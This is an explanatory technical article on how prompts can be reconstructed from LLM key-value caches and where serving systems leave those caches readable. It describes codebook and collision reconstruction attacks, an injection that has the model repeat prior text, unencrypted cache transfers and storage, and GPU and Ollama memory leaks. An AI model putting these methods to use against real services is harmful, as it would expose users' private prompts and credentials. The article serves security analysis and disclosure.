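# Recovering prompt text from exposed key-value cache contents

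## What a key-value cache contains and who might read it

A key-value cache, or KV cache, is a set of intermediate results that a serving system keeps while a large language model processes a prompt and generates an answer. These results are long lists of numbers that don't look like text, but the model computes them from the text by fixed arithmetic, and for many models the weights used in that arithmetic are public. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts from the caches of several open models, in the best cases almost word for word. Someone with a copy of the cache may therefore be able to recover the conversation, though how much they can recover depends on what the cache stores and what else they know.

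### From text to keys and values

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each token has its own row of 4,096 numbers in a table of embeddings, and that row is the token's starting vector. The vector then passes through the model's 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector for one token position between two layers is called the hidden state.

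Attention is the step in a layer that carries information from one position to another. For each position i the layer takes its input x (the hidden state after a rescaling, or normalization) and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_i = x_i W_q R_i  k_i = x_i W_k R_i  v_i = x_i W_v

R_i is the rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that attention can take position into account. RoPE does not rotate values. It uses no secret, so anyone who knows a key's position can undo the rotation.

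To compute the attention output at position i, the layer takes the dot product of q_i with every key up to and including k_i, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and sums the corresponding values using those weights. The result goes into the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input.

The contents of x change with depth. In the first layer, x is just the normalized embedding, so it depends only on the token. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, write the first-layer value of a token t as v(t) = W_V N(E[t]) + β, where E is the embedding table, N the normalization and β a constant that some models add. Every quantity on the right is part of the model's weights, so a given token produces the same first-layer value at position 3 and at position 3,000, whoever typed it. Someone with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B can compute the values for all 128,256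 tokens in advance and use them as a codebook, which would take up about 260 megabytes. The same method works for first-layer keys once the rotation is removed. Yi and colleagues limit the formula to models that do not mix position information into the embeddings.

In later layers, x already includes information that attention brought in from earlier positions. The key for "bank" after "river" therefore differs from the key for "bank" after "central", and no fixed codebook covers both. But nothing after position i can alter x_i, so an attacker who has worked out the first i − 1 tokens can try candidates for the next one and compare the results with the stolen entry. Luo and colleagues built their collision attack on this.

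### Why the system keeps keys and values but not queries

The same one-way dependence makes caching possible. A model generates its answer one token at a time. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of the prompt "Time flies", to which the model adds "fast". To generate the next token, the model needs a query, a key and a value for "fast" at each layer, plus the keys and values of "Time" and "flies", because the new query attends to them. Without stored copies, the system would have to run the whole text through every layer again at each step. The copies remain valid because, as Hugging Face's *Caching* documentation explains, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it.

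The system discards each query after using it, because the query at position i is needed only to compute the output at that position. As Luo and colleagues point out, someone who wants the model to continue from a stolen cache must therefore feed in at least one new token to create a new query. Their injection attack feeds in an instruction to repeat the preceding text.

A language model processes a prompt and generates an answer in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it generates the answer token by token, and each step reads the entire cache and appends one new entry per layer. The cache therefore comes to hold the answer as well as the prompt. The prompt often includes more than what the user has just typed. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) mentions long system instructions,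 retrieved documents and earlier turns of a chat, all of which leave entries in the cache.

Serving engines spread the cache across memory rather than keeping it in one continuous stretch. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the open-source engine vLLM, adapted paging from operating systems to divide the cache into equal-sized blocks, typically of 16 token positions each. A block table records which block holds which part of which text, and requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. Someone reading raw memory without that table would find runs of 16 tokens and have to work out how they fit together.

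Blocks can also stay in memory after the request that filled them has finished. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation, the engine puts a finished request's blocks into a queue of free blocks but leaves them available for reuse until it needs the space. When it evicts a block, it removes the block's identifier and hash from its index. The documentation does not list overwriting the stored numbers as a step.

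### How wide the stored vectors are

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. In the original multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value, and the keys of all heads together are as wide as the hidden state. Storing and reading these keys and values takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. This is the same as multi-query attention when there is one group, and the same as multi-head attention when there are as many groups as query heads.

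Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its keys are 1,024 numbers wide, a quarter of the 4,096 in the hidden state. The designers did this to save memory, but it also hinders the most direct attack. Undoing the multiplication by W_k means solving 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns, which has no unique solution. This offers less protection in at least the first layer, where x must be one of 128,256 known vectors and an attacker can identify it with a lookup.

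The Chinese company DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which goes further by compressing the layer's input into a single latent vector, from which fixed matrices can regenerate the keys and values of every head. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system that caches only this latent vector and one small key that carries the rotary position information. They are usually 512 and 64 numbers long, respectively. This compression is not encryption, because the compressing matrix is part of the model's weights, just as W_k is. In the first layer, the latent vector again depends only on the token.

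Raschka counts 24 open-weight models that use latent attention or a close relative, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, and the newest differ further from the textbook design. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 keeps the separate 64-number key but applies no positional encoding to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a context of a million tokens, that family's cache is about 2% of the size a common grouped-query design would need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares part of its cache across layers and stores the main part at four bits per number. A recovery result for a multi-head or grouped-query model may also hold for these caches, but that would need testing.

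### How large the cache gets

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the standard formula for models that store full keys and values. The bytes per token are 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) supply the figures for Llama-3.1-8B. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

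2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB per token

One block of 16 tokens takes 2 MiB in the cache. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB, while the same prompt as plain English text would take about 40 kilobytes. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 16 GiB, roughly the size of the model's weights.

The design of the attention step makes a large difference to these numbers. The comparison below combines figures from Singh with those that Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report for their own model in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, all at 16 bits.

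| Model | Attention | Layers | Hidden state width | Numbers stored per token and layer | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Multi-head | 40 | 5,120 | 10,240 | 819,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped-query | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Grouped-query | 126 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 516,096 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 61 | about 7,000 | 576 | 70,272 |

Even the smallest of these is far larger than it needs to be to identify a token. Picking one token out of 128,256 takes 17 bits, and Llama-3.1-8B stores about a million bits per token in its cache. This leaves little reason to expect the text to be lost by accident, though it does not prove that the text can be recovered.

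The cache can be too large for GPU memory. Li and colleagues calculate that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each to a 70-billion-parameter model need close to a tebibyte of cache, while a high-end GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory. Operators therefore offload blocks of the cache to host memory, disks or remote stores, and some run prefill and decode on different machines, which sends the cache across a network. Each of these moves adds a place where somebody might read the cache.

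The cache's size is also the usual argument against encrypting it. Luo and colleagues write that services generally encrypt the connection to the user but almost always process, send and store the cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes would take too long. They had some stake in this view, since they were proposing a faster alternative. Yi and colleagues have since built an authenticated-encryption scheme for cache blocks and run it inside vLLM, which suggests it is at least debatable whether encryption is too slow.

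### Who could read the tensors, and what else they need

The infrastructure operator has the easiest access to the cache. In an ordinary service this hardly matters, because whoever runs the model receives the prompt as text anyway. It matters when the service is meant to keep the text from the operator. Luo and colleagues consider a service that handles prompts inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator, but moves the large cache outside it to maintain speed. Yi and colleagues consider an operator who can read a pool of offloaded caches but may not be able to see the requests any other way.

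Other readers would need a mistake or a gap in the defences:

- A co-tenant, meaning another customer on the same hardware or the same shared store, would need a failure of the isolation between customers.
- A network observer would need a position inside the serving cluster. vLLM's *Security* documentation describes all traffic between machines, cache transfers included, as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network.
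- The holder of a discarded disk could read whatever an offloading system wrote there in plaintext, if nobody erased it.
- Another process on the same machine might find old blocks in memory that nobody cleared.

Timing attacks are a separate subject. In the form that *CachePrune* (2026) describes, a customer never sees the tensors, but sends guessed text and infers from a faster reply that somebody else's matching entry was in the cache.

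The attacks that Luo et al. and Yi et al. describe require the model's weights and tokenizer as well as the cached tensors. A service's operator has the weights and tokenizer, and anyone can get them if the model is open. Someone who found a disk from a company with a secret model would be in a much weaker position.

Having roughly the right model may not be enough either. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stored numbers for identical text can change with the adapter (a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one task), the numerical precision of the weights, and the version of the weights. A reader who assumes the wrong storage format will also misinterpret the bytes. Many systems round cached numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues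 methods that go below 2 bits.

The attacker also has to know the cache's layout, meaning which layer and heads a block belongs to and how many tokens it covers. Large deployments often split the heads across GPUs, so one machine's memory holds only a slice of each key. Some of this information may come with the stolen data. Song and colleagues found that LMCache, an open-source system for sharing caches between machines, builds its storage keys from a hash of the tokens, the model name, the number of GPUs sharing the model, the worker's rank among them and the number format. If the cache is obfuscated, the attacker may also have to submit their own prompts and look at the protected result, which cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack.

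Researchers do not all mean the same thing by a successful recovery. Suppose the prompt was "Send 900 euros to Anna on Friday".

| Standard of success | What the attacker obtains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The same tokens in the same order | "Send 900 euros to Anna on Friday" |
| Token multiset | The tokens of a block with their counts, without their order | Anna, euros, Friday, on, Send, to, 900 |
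| Gist | A paraphrase or summary | A request to pay someone called Anna |
| Choice among candidates | The right item from a list that the attacker brought along | "Anna", from a list of 100 first names |

Luo and colleagues aim for exact text because they regard recovering it as the most severe breach of privacy, since it gives the attacker the exact credentials, personal data or proprietary logic in the prompt. They score their reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Yi and colleagues aim first for the multiset. Their second goal, choosing among candidates, is conditional because the attacker must already have a list containing the answer.

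The standards have no simple ranking. An unordered bag of 16 tokens can reveal a card number's digits that a fluent summary would leave out, while a summary may reveal an intention that is hard to infer from the bag. Percentages under different standards are also not comparable, because a random guess has a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking the right name from a hundred but practically no chance of matching a whole prompt.

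## Where serving systems store and send the cache

A 10,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B produces a 1.3 GB cache, which may never leave the GPU on a single machine. In a large deployment, the cache's blocks can move to a second GPU, then to host memory, and then to a disk or shared store. Most of these moves leave a copy behind.

Four open-source projects cover most of that route. vLLM runs the model, and LMCache keeps caches outside the GPU. Dynamo, NVIDIA's framework for spreading inference over many machines, moves caches with a transfer library called NIXL. Mooncake is a distributed cache store from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The projects' documentation is good evidence of where the software puts readable data when an operator follows the instructions. It can't show how any commercial provider has configured its systems, or that anyone has ever read a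 cache without permission.

### From the prefill machine to the decode machine

NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* describes a setup in which one worker computes the prompt's cache and a second receives it over NIXL and generates the answer. The first worker can't free its cache blocks as soon as it finishes, because the second may be busy and may not have fetched them yet. According to vLLM's *NIXL KV Cache Lease Renewal*, the blocks stay in GPU memory until then, and originally the only limit was a 480-second timeout. If the second worker's machine crashed, several gigabytes of useless cache could stay in memory for eight minutes.

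Since version 0.22, vLLM has used a lease instead, as described in *Disaggregated Serving* from llm-d, a project that runs vLLM on Kubernetes clusters. The lease lasts 30 seconds, and regular signals from the decode machine extend it by 20 seconds at a time while the request is queued or running there. If the signals stop, the prefill machine frees the blocks within 20 seconds, though freeing a block does not necessarily erase it. When a user cancels a request, the decode machine normally sends a message to free the blocks at once. If the user cancels after the request leaves the prefill machine but before it reaches the decode machine, the decode machine sends no message and the blocks stay until the lease runs out.

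The transfer copies the cache as it is stored in GPU memory, so each number crosses the network at the precision the engine keeps it in, such as 16 or 8 bits. According to llm-d, both machines must run compatible versions because NIXL reads the other GPU's memory directly and different attention code can lay out the cache differently.

Operators usually want remote direct memory access (RDMA) for this step, in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. On Amazon's cloud, NVIDIA measured about 9.6 GB per second with RDMA and about 100 MB per second over an ordinary TCP connection. At those rates, the 1.3 GB cache would take 0.14 seconds to send with RDMA and 13 seconds over TCP. NVIDIA calls RDMA a requirement for production. It recommends RDMA even for two workers on the same machine, because its faster GPU-to-GPU link does not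 work between separate Kubernetes pods.

Caches can now travel in both directions between prefill and decode machines. In October 2026, vLLM (2026) announced a mode in which the prefill machine writes directly into the decode machine's memory, and another in which prefill machines fetch caches back from decode machines on later turns of a conversation. The second mode can send cached data from the model's earlier answers across the network, as well as from the user's prompts.

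vLLM's warning that traffic between machines is "insecure by default" applies to all of these transfers. PyTorch's distributed functions, which carry part of vLLM's internal traffic, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks, according to vLLM. The warning is not new: vLLM's *Security Guide* for version 0.8.5 already had it, and the security page for version 0.16.0 repeated it. vLLM had reached version 0.28 by August 2026, and a later release may have changed the wording. But vLLM's *KV Offloading Usage Guide*, as it stood in September 2026, lists no encryption setting for transfers between vLLM instances.

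The main protection is therefore the isolated network that vLLM is meant to run on. But OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* records that one KV-transfer interface, intended for a private network, listened on every network the machine was attached to, though Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* calls the affected configuration niche.

The newer defaults are safer. The control ports of the NIXL connector and vLLM's peer-to-peer tier accept connections only from the same machine until the operator changes the address. Operators have to change it to run the service across several machines, and the remaining check on peers is weak. Instances compare the seeds they use for hashing blocks and reject a peer whose seed differs. By default every instance uses the same fixed seed, so this check probably won't stop an intruder, though it will catch a badly configured server.

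NVIDIA's recommended production settings for Dynamo don't turn on encryption either. They select the transport and how memory is registered with the network card. An operator could still encrypt the underlying network without changing vLLM or NIXL.

### Host memory

Offloading happens only if an operator turns it on. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes vLLM's current design, in which every offloaded block goes to host memory first and reaches disks or other machines only from there. Once offloading is on, vLLM copies blocks as it completes them instead of waiting for GPU memory to fill up, so even a short conversation on a quiet server leaves a second copy in host memory.

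By default, vLLM offloads the prompt's cache blocks to host memory but skips those it fills during decode. In a chat, this usually keeps an answer out of host memory only until the next message, which sends the earlier answers back to the model as part of the prompt.

In an example from llm-d, each server has 400 GB of host memory for the cache, enough for about 300 prompts of 10,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. Somebody who copied one host's memory once could therefore obtain the conversations of many users.

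Ozeri and colleagues' design also saves an attacker from having to reassemble keys split across several GPUs, because vLLM gathers the slices on the way to host memory. Each page then holds one block of one layer with all its heads side by side, in a layout that stays the same across GPU types and attention software. This layout is meant to let differently configured servers share blocks without conversion, but it also means an attacker doesn't need to convert them.

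Other software on the host may share the memory by design. In May, vLLM (2026) described one such system, PegaFlow. All engines on a host use one pool of cached blocks, and engines on other hosts read from it by RDMA. Once the connection is set up, these reads bypass the host's processor. This makes them fast, but presumably also leaves software on the host with no easy way to check or log each one.

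LMCache keeps its own copies in host memory. Under the default policy in LMCache's *Secondary KV Storage*, it also writes every block to the persistent store and keeps the memory copy. When memory use passes 80%, the usual eviction policy removes the least recently used entries, about a fifth of the total at a time. A block may therefore stay in memory for minutes on a busy server, or until the process restarts on a quiet one.

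Everything at this stage is readable to someone with administrator rights on the host, who needs no exploit.

### Disks and shared stores

vLLM's filesystem tier writes each chunk (one block, unless the operator chooses a larger size) to a ".bin" file, which may remain after the server stops. Ozeri and colleagues explain that a storage tier reads directly from the host memory region with no serialization step, so the file holds the same raw numbers as that memory.

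vLLM names the cache directory after the model and puts a configuration file in it that records the block size and the number of cache groups. Someone who found the disk would learn which model to download and much of how to read the data. They might still have to match up files, because the vLLM project describes a separate subdirectory for each worker's rank.

Each file's name is a hash of the block's content, chained to the blocks before it. Two servers that process the same text produce the same name, so each can find blocks the other has stored. This naming also creates a smaller leak, because someone who can list the directory but not open the files could compute the name for a guessed text and check whether that file exists. The guess would have to be exact from the first token on.

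FlexLLMGen, an engine that runs large models on a single GPU, uses a different layout. According to *DUAL-BLADE* (2026), it creates two files per layer, one for keys and one for values, so a 32-layer model has 64 files. The paper also explains that writes go first into the operating system's page cache, an area of ordinary memory, and reach the SSD later, so a block exists in both places for a time.

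LMCache can write to a local or network filesystem, an S3 bucket, a Redis or Valkey database, or Mooncake, among others. A service with many customers often keeps their caches in the same store. In *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, Cao (2026) warns that anyone who can read the store can read all of those caches, and that this access could come through a misconfigured bucket policy, a snapshot, or a storage administrator outside the team that runs the model. The warning comes from LMCache's own developers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of their default, although they were announcing a remedy.

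The connection to the store is often unprotected by default as well. LMCache's *Valkey* lists the defaults for that database as no TLS (the usual encryption for network connections), an empty password and no expiry time. An operator can set all three, and some managed cloud databases require TLS. vLLM's object-store tier supports the usual cloud credentials but uses plain HTTP unless the operator selects HTTPS. Perhaps the main risk is that a new deployment on a trusted network would work without any of these protections, so no failure would prompt someone to add them.

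Some stores compress the cached numbers. LMCache's *KV Cache Compression* offers rounding to 8 bits, which halves the size, and TurboQuant, which can go down to 3 bits per number. Both are optional and apply to one store at a time. Without them, LMCache writes the raw bytes. Rounding loses precision, but the rounded values can be read without a secret key.

vLLM can publish events that list the cache blocks it has stored, so that a router can send each request to the machine whose blocks best match it. With the optional setting `self_describing_kv_events`, these events include the token IDs, so an attacker who reads them can recover the text with the model's tokenizer and doesn't need the cache. The setting is off by default and has no effect unless cache events are also on.

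### Reuse and deletion

When the user sends another message, vLLM looks for the matching blocks in host memory and then in each lower tier in the configured order. It loads the first copy it finds into the GPU through host memory. LMCache works similarly, and by default keeps the reloaded copy in memory for later requests. Reuse can therefore return a conversation's cached data to memory from which it had been removed.

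Eviction works on one tier at a time. Ozeri and colleagues point out that blocks evicted from host memory survive in whichever secondary tier received them. A log entry recording an eviction therefore doesn't show that the data is gone.

| Where the cache is | Default form | Protection an operator can add | What ends its storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU of a vLLM prefill machine | The engine's own format | Isolated network | The decode machine reads it, or the lease lapses |
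| vLLM host memory | Plain | Access controls of the host | Lack of space |
| vLLM filesystem tier | Plain files | File permissions, disk encryption | The storage system or an administrator |
| vLLM object store | Plain, sent over http | https, credentials, the store's own encryption | The store's own rules |
| LMCache in Valkey | Plain, no TLS or password | TLS, password, LMCache encryption | The server's eviction policy, or an expiry time if set |
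| LMCache filesystem store | Plain files | LMCache encryption, file permissions | An administrator |
| Mooncake behind LMCache | Plain | LMCache encryption | Mooncake, since LMCache does not evict there |

LMCache's adapter for ordinary filesystems has no eviction support, and its delete function does nothing. vLLM's guide lists no size limit or expiry time for its filesystem tier. If an operator changes the model or the block size, vLLM starts a new directory and abandons the old one. The guide calls the old directory "orphaned but harmless" and suggests deleting it to reclaim space. The old files are harmless in that they can't cause wrong answers, but they are a worse confidentiality problem than live ones because nobody has a reason to look at them.

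Storage vendors present long retention as an advantage. NetApp says offloaded entries can stay for as long as capacity allows. MinIO's cache store controls eviction itself, and vLLM has no setting for it. Longer retention saves computation, so there is little incentive to delete entries early.

Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete its cached blocks. Systems usually remove blocks because space runs out, a set expiry time passes, or an administrator issues a command. Several conversations may also share the same blocks, which would make it harder to delete one person's data. An experimental control in vLLM lets the software that submits a request limit how many of the request's tokens can be offloaded, so a service could offload its standard instructions but not what the user typed. A limit of zero turns offloading off for that request.

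### LMCache's optional encryption

In August 2026 LMCache added encryption at rest. It encrypts data between host memory and the persistent store, so one mechanism covers files, buckets and databases. Cao writes that it works with any of LMCache's storage adapters. The cipher, AES-GCM, provides authenticated encryption, so if someone alters a stored chunk, the check fails and the engine treats the chunk as missing and recomputes it. Each chunk carries its own random starting value and a 16-byte tag, for a total of 29 extra bytes in the original format. Cao expects storage delays to mask the time encryption takes.

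LMCache's encryption does not cover the cache in GPU or host memory. It protects stored data from someone who gains access only to the bucket, but each customer's key is derived from one master key, so a compromised server that holds the master key can decrypt every customer's data. Object names also stay visible. They contain a customer identifier and a hash of the content, which let an observer see who stored what and whether two customers stored the same text. The master key has to be changed manually, and changing it means discarding the cache and filling it again.

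Encryption is off unless the operator configures it. The operator also has to set up other ordinary protections, such as disk encryption and private networks, and many surely use some of these. Disk encryption protects the files from someone who finds a discarded disk, but not from an administrator who reads them while the system is running.

### Do confidential services leave the cache outside?

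The exposure matters most for services that process prompts in a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hide them from the infrastructure operator. In the scenario Luo and colleagues present, such services deliberately keep the cache outside the TEE to get enough throughput. The operator would then have the cache without exploiting anything. If this design is common, the paper's attacks apply to the services that people choose for privacy.

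In both places where they make the claim, they cite only a 2025 conference paper called *SCX*. The project's code page, published by the GitHub user yuanmu97, describes SCX as a novel approach to confidential inference that protects a model's internal states with random permutations and encoding. The paper shows that researchers take the problem of an exposed cache seriously, but a proposed design is weak evidence of what running services do.

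The claim was more plausible for older hardware. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little protected memory, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains, so a cache of more than a gigabyte per prompt would have fit poorly. Newer TEEs protect an entire virtual machine. According to *OTRO* (2026), they can cover several terabytes of memory, and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can add their own memory to the protected area. *OTRO* also reports that companies including Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on these TEEs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of CPU and GPU TEEs, measured whole Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters running inside them. Lack of space is therefore no longer a good reason to expect the cache to be outside protected memory.

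Speed might still be a reason to leave the protection off. A protected virtual machine and a protected GPU have to exchange data through a secure channel, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that restoring a cache took about twice as long in such a setup. An operator who relies heavily on offloading would notice the delay and might be tempted to avoid it. But the same measurement shows that engineers can offload and restore a cache with the protection on.

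Two arrangements would still match what Luo and colleagues describe. In the first, only the CPU side is protected. Data for the GPU then passes through shared memory outside the trusted boundary, and the unprotected GPU has to hold the cache in a form it can compute with. In the second, both the virtual machine and the GPU are protected, but the service writes old blocks to an external disk or bucket, where the TEE does not protect them. With LMCache's default settings, the blocks would arrive unencrypted, and the storage administrator could read them.

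The second arrangement seems more likely to occur by accident, since someone only has to add a storage option for performance without thinking of it as part of the confidential system. In their threat model, Luo and colleagues name no provider that runs either arrangement. To tell whether a particular service does, one would need to know whether offloading is on, where the blocks go, and whether the service encrypts them before they leave the protected machine.

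## Memory leaks that exposed model data

A storage administrator can read an unencrypted cache with the access the job provides, but most other people would need a flaw that lets one program or user read another's memory. Researchers have been finding such flaws in GPUs for at least a decade, and since 2024 they have used several leaks to obtain text from language models. In almost every case, they recovered the text from data other than keys and values.

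### Pictures left in GPU memory

Operating systems clear the memory a program has released before giving it to another program. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao et al., 2016) showed that GPUs, which manage their own memory, did not guarantee this. A program running under an ordinary user account could request GPU memory and read what an earlier program had left there.

Their attack program began by filling the GPU's memory with a fixed value so it could recognize anything written later. It then checked at intervals how much memory was free. A sudden increase meant an application had just released a chunk, and the program copied it. The researchers recovered pieces of web pages from Google Chrome, including the address bar, an account name and email titles. They also recovered fragments of PDF text from Adobe Reader. The image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab leaked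 data too.

The copied memory had no labels, so the researchers had to find pictures of a few kilobytes or megabytes among gigabytes of other data. They recognized picture data by its transparency values, which take up every fourth byte and are nearly always 0 or 255. Neighboring rows of a picture look alike, so they worked out its width from the interval at which the data repeated. Someone who copied a GPU's memory during inference would similarly have to work out how the data was divided into layers and heads.

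Before this work, people had rated the leak as low-risk, partly because they thought nobody could make sense of the raw memory. People could underestimate the risk of an exposed KV cache for the same reason.

Other researchers found leftover data in most kinds of GPU memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes leaks through registers, shared memory and global memory, including one that worked across users and login sessions. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), the attacks needed only user-level access, and vendors have since patched many of the flaws.

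### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits applied this kind of leak to a language model. It found that some GPUs did not clear their local memory between programs.

Each of a GPU's many compute units has a small, fast local memory that programs use as a scratchpad. NVIDIA calls it shared memory. It typically holds 16 to 64 KB. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 units with 64 KB each, a little over 5 MB in total. A KV cache is normally far too large for this memory, so serving engines keep it in the GPU's main memory, also called global memory.

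Software runs on a GPU as a series of short programs called kernels, each of which does one step, such as a matrix multiplication. On the affected GPUs, a kernel could read what the previous kernel had left in local memory, even if the previous kernel belonged to another user or ran in another container. Trail of Bits wrote a "listener" kernel in fewer than ten lines of code. It declared an array as large as local memory, wrote nothing to it, and copied its contents to global memory, where an ordinary program could inspect them. To test a device, the researchers ran a second program that repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, and checked whether the listener read that number.

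In the attack on a language model, the victim was chatting with a seven-billion-parameter model running on the AMD card in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source engine. The listener could collect about 5.5 MB each time it ran, or about 181 MB per query, which matches one reading for each of the model's roughly 33 layers. Most of this data was fragments of large matrices. Over one pass through the model, the data included about 80 MB of weights, which Trail of Bits judged enough to identify an open model. The attacker could then download the complete weights.

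The attacker recovered the victim's text from the last layer's hidden state at the current position. A model multiplies this vector by a weight matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In this model the matrix took up about 128 MB, but the vector was only about 4 KB and fit entirely in local memory. The listener recognized it as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side. With the downloaded weights, the attacker could repeat the multiplication and see which token the victim's model was about to produce.

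The attack therefore used the input to the output layer, a tensor the KV cache does not store, to reconstruct the model's answer as the model generated it. Trail of Bits did not reconstruct the prompt. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) incorrectly describes LeftoverLocals as a practical method for "intercepting the KV cache from GPU local memory". Some attention kernels load pieces of the keys and values into local memory, so the same flaw might expose those pieces, but Trail of Bits did not demonstrate this.

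The difference affects how hard the attack is. The listener had to run right after the output layer, once for every token. When it ran too late, it missed a token, and when it ran twice, it recorded the same token twice. Sometimes it produced a related word instead of the right one, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon. An attacker with a copy of the KV cache would have data from the whole conversation at once and wouldn't need to time the reads this precisely.

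Trail of Bits also slightly modified the victim's software. The standard llama.cpp code kept partial sums in local memory instead of the whole vector, so the researchers replaced its multiplication kernel with a more conventional one. They wrote that a more complex attack could achieve the same result without this change, but they did not build one.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper version of the disclosure, gives the vendors' status as of February 1, 2024.

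| Vendor | Result of the tests | Status in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak | Still affected, with AMD looking into mitigations |
| Apple | Leak | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak, but Google found one on other devices | Fix released in December 2023 |
| Arm | Data other than zeros, which Arm said did not come from a leak | Not affected, according to Arm |
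| NVIDIA | Only zeros | Not affected, according to NVIDIA |
| Intel | Only zeros | No response |

The CERT Coordination Center, which helped coordinate the disclosure, also notes that the tests did not find the flaw on NVIDIA devices. LeftoverLocals therefore matters less for large AI services, many of which run on NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA may have dealt with the problem earlier because academic researchers had already found leaks in its products. Trail of Bits also thought that cloud providers were unlikely to let two customers use one GPU at the same time, though it observed the leak on Linux servers with several users and between Docker containers.

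The remedy is to clear the GPU's local memory between kernels, as NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs already seemed to do. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD cards used a separate kernel to clear it, so a listener could run before the memory was cleared. Trail of Bits recommended combining the computation and the clearing into a single step that no other kernel can interrupt.

### Prompts in Ollama's memory

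Ollama is a popular program for running open models on a personal computer or a company's own server. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the security company Cyera, disclosed CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that let anyone who could reach an unpatched Ollama server over the network copy parts of its memory without a password.

Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert the weights to a different number format. The file records how many numbers each tensor contains, and Ollama did not check this count against the data actually in the file. If the count was too high, the conversion read past the end of the data and into the heap, where a running program keeps much of its working data. Ollama then saved whatever it had read as part of the new model, which an attacker could send to their own server using Ollama's ordinary function for publishing models.

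In Cyera's demonstration, three users were sending messages to Llama 3.1 on one Ollama server. The stolen file contained user prompts, system prompts from other models, and the server's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The prompts were in plain text. Cyera does not list cached keys and values among the leaked data. An attacker who had the text would have no reason to look for them and would not need the model's weights or tokenizer.

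Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used the internet search engine Shodan and counted only 32,723 on July 4, two months after Cyera's disclosure. Some operators may have taken their servers offline in between, but differences in counting methods probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure shows how many of the reachable servers were unpatched or attacked.

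Accounts also differ on why so many servers were exposed. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many operators change this setting. OSV lists version 0.17.1 as the first with a fix. Cyera reported the flaw on February 2 and confirmed a proposed fix on February 25, but the public vulnerability record did not appear until May. Cyera had warned Ollama that users might delay an update if they weren't told it fixed a security problem.

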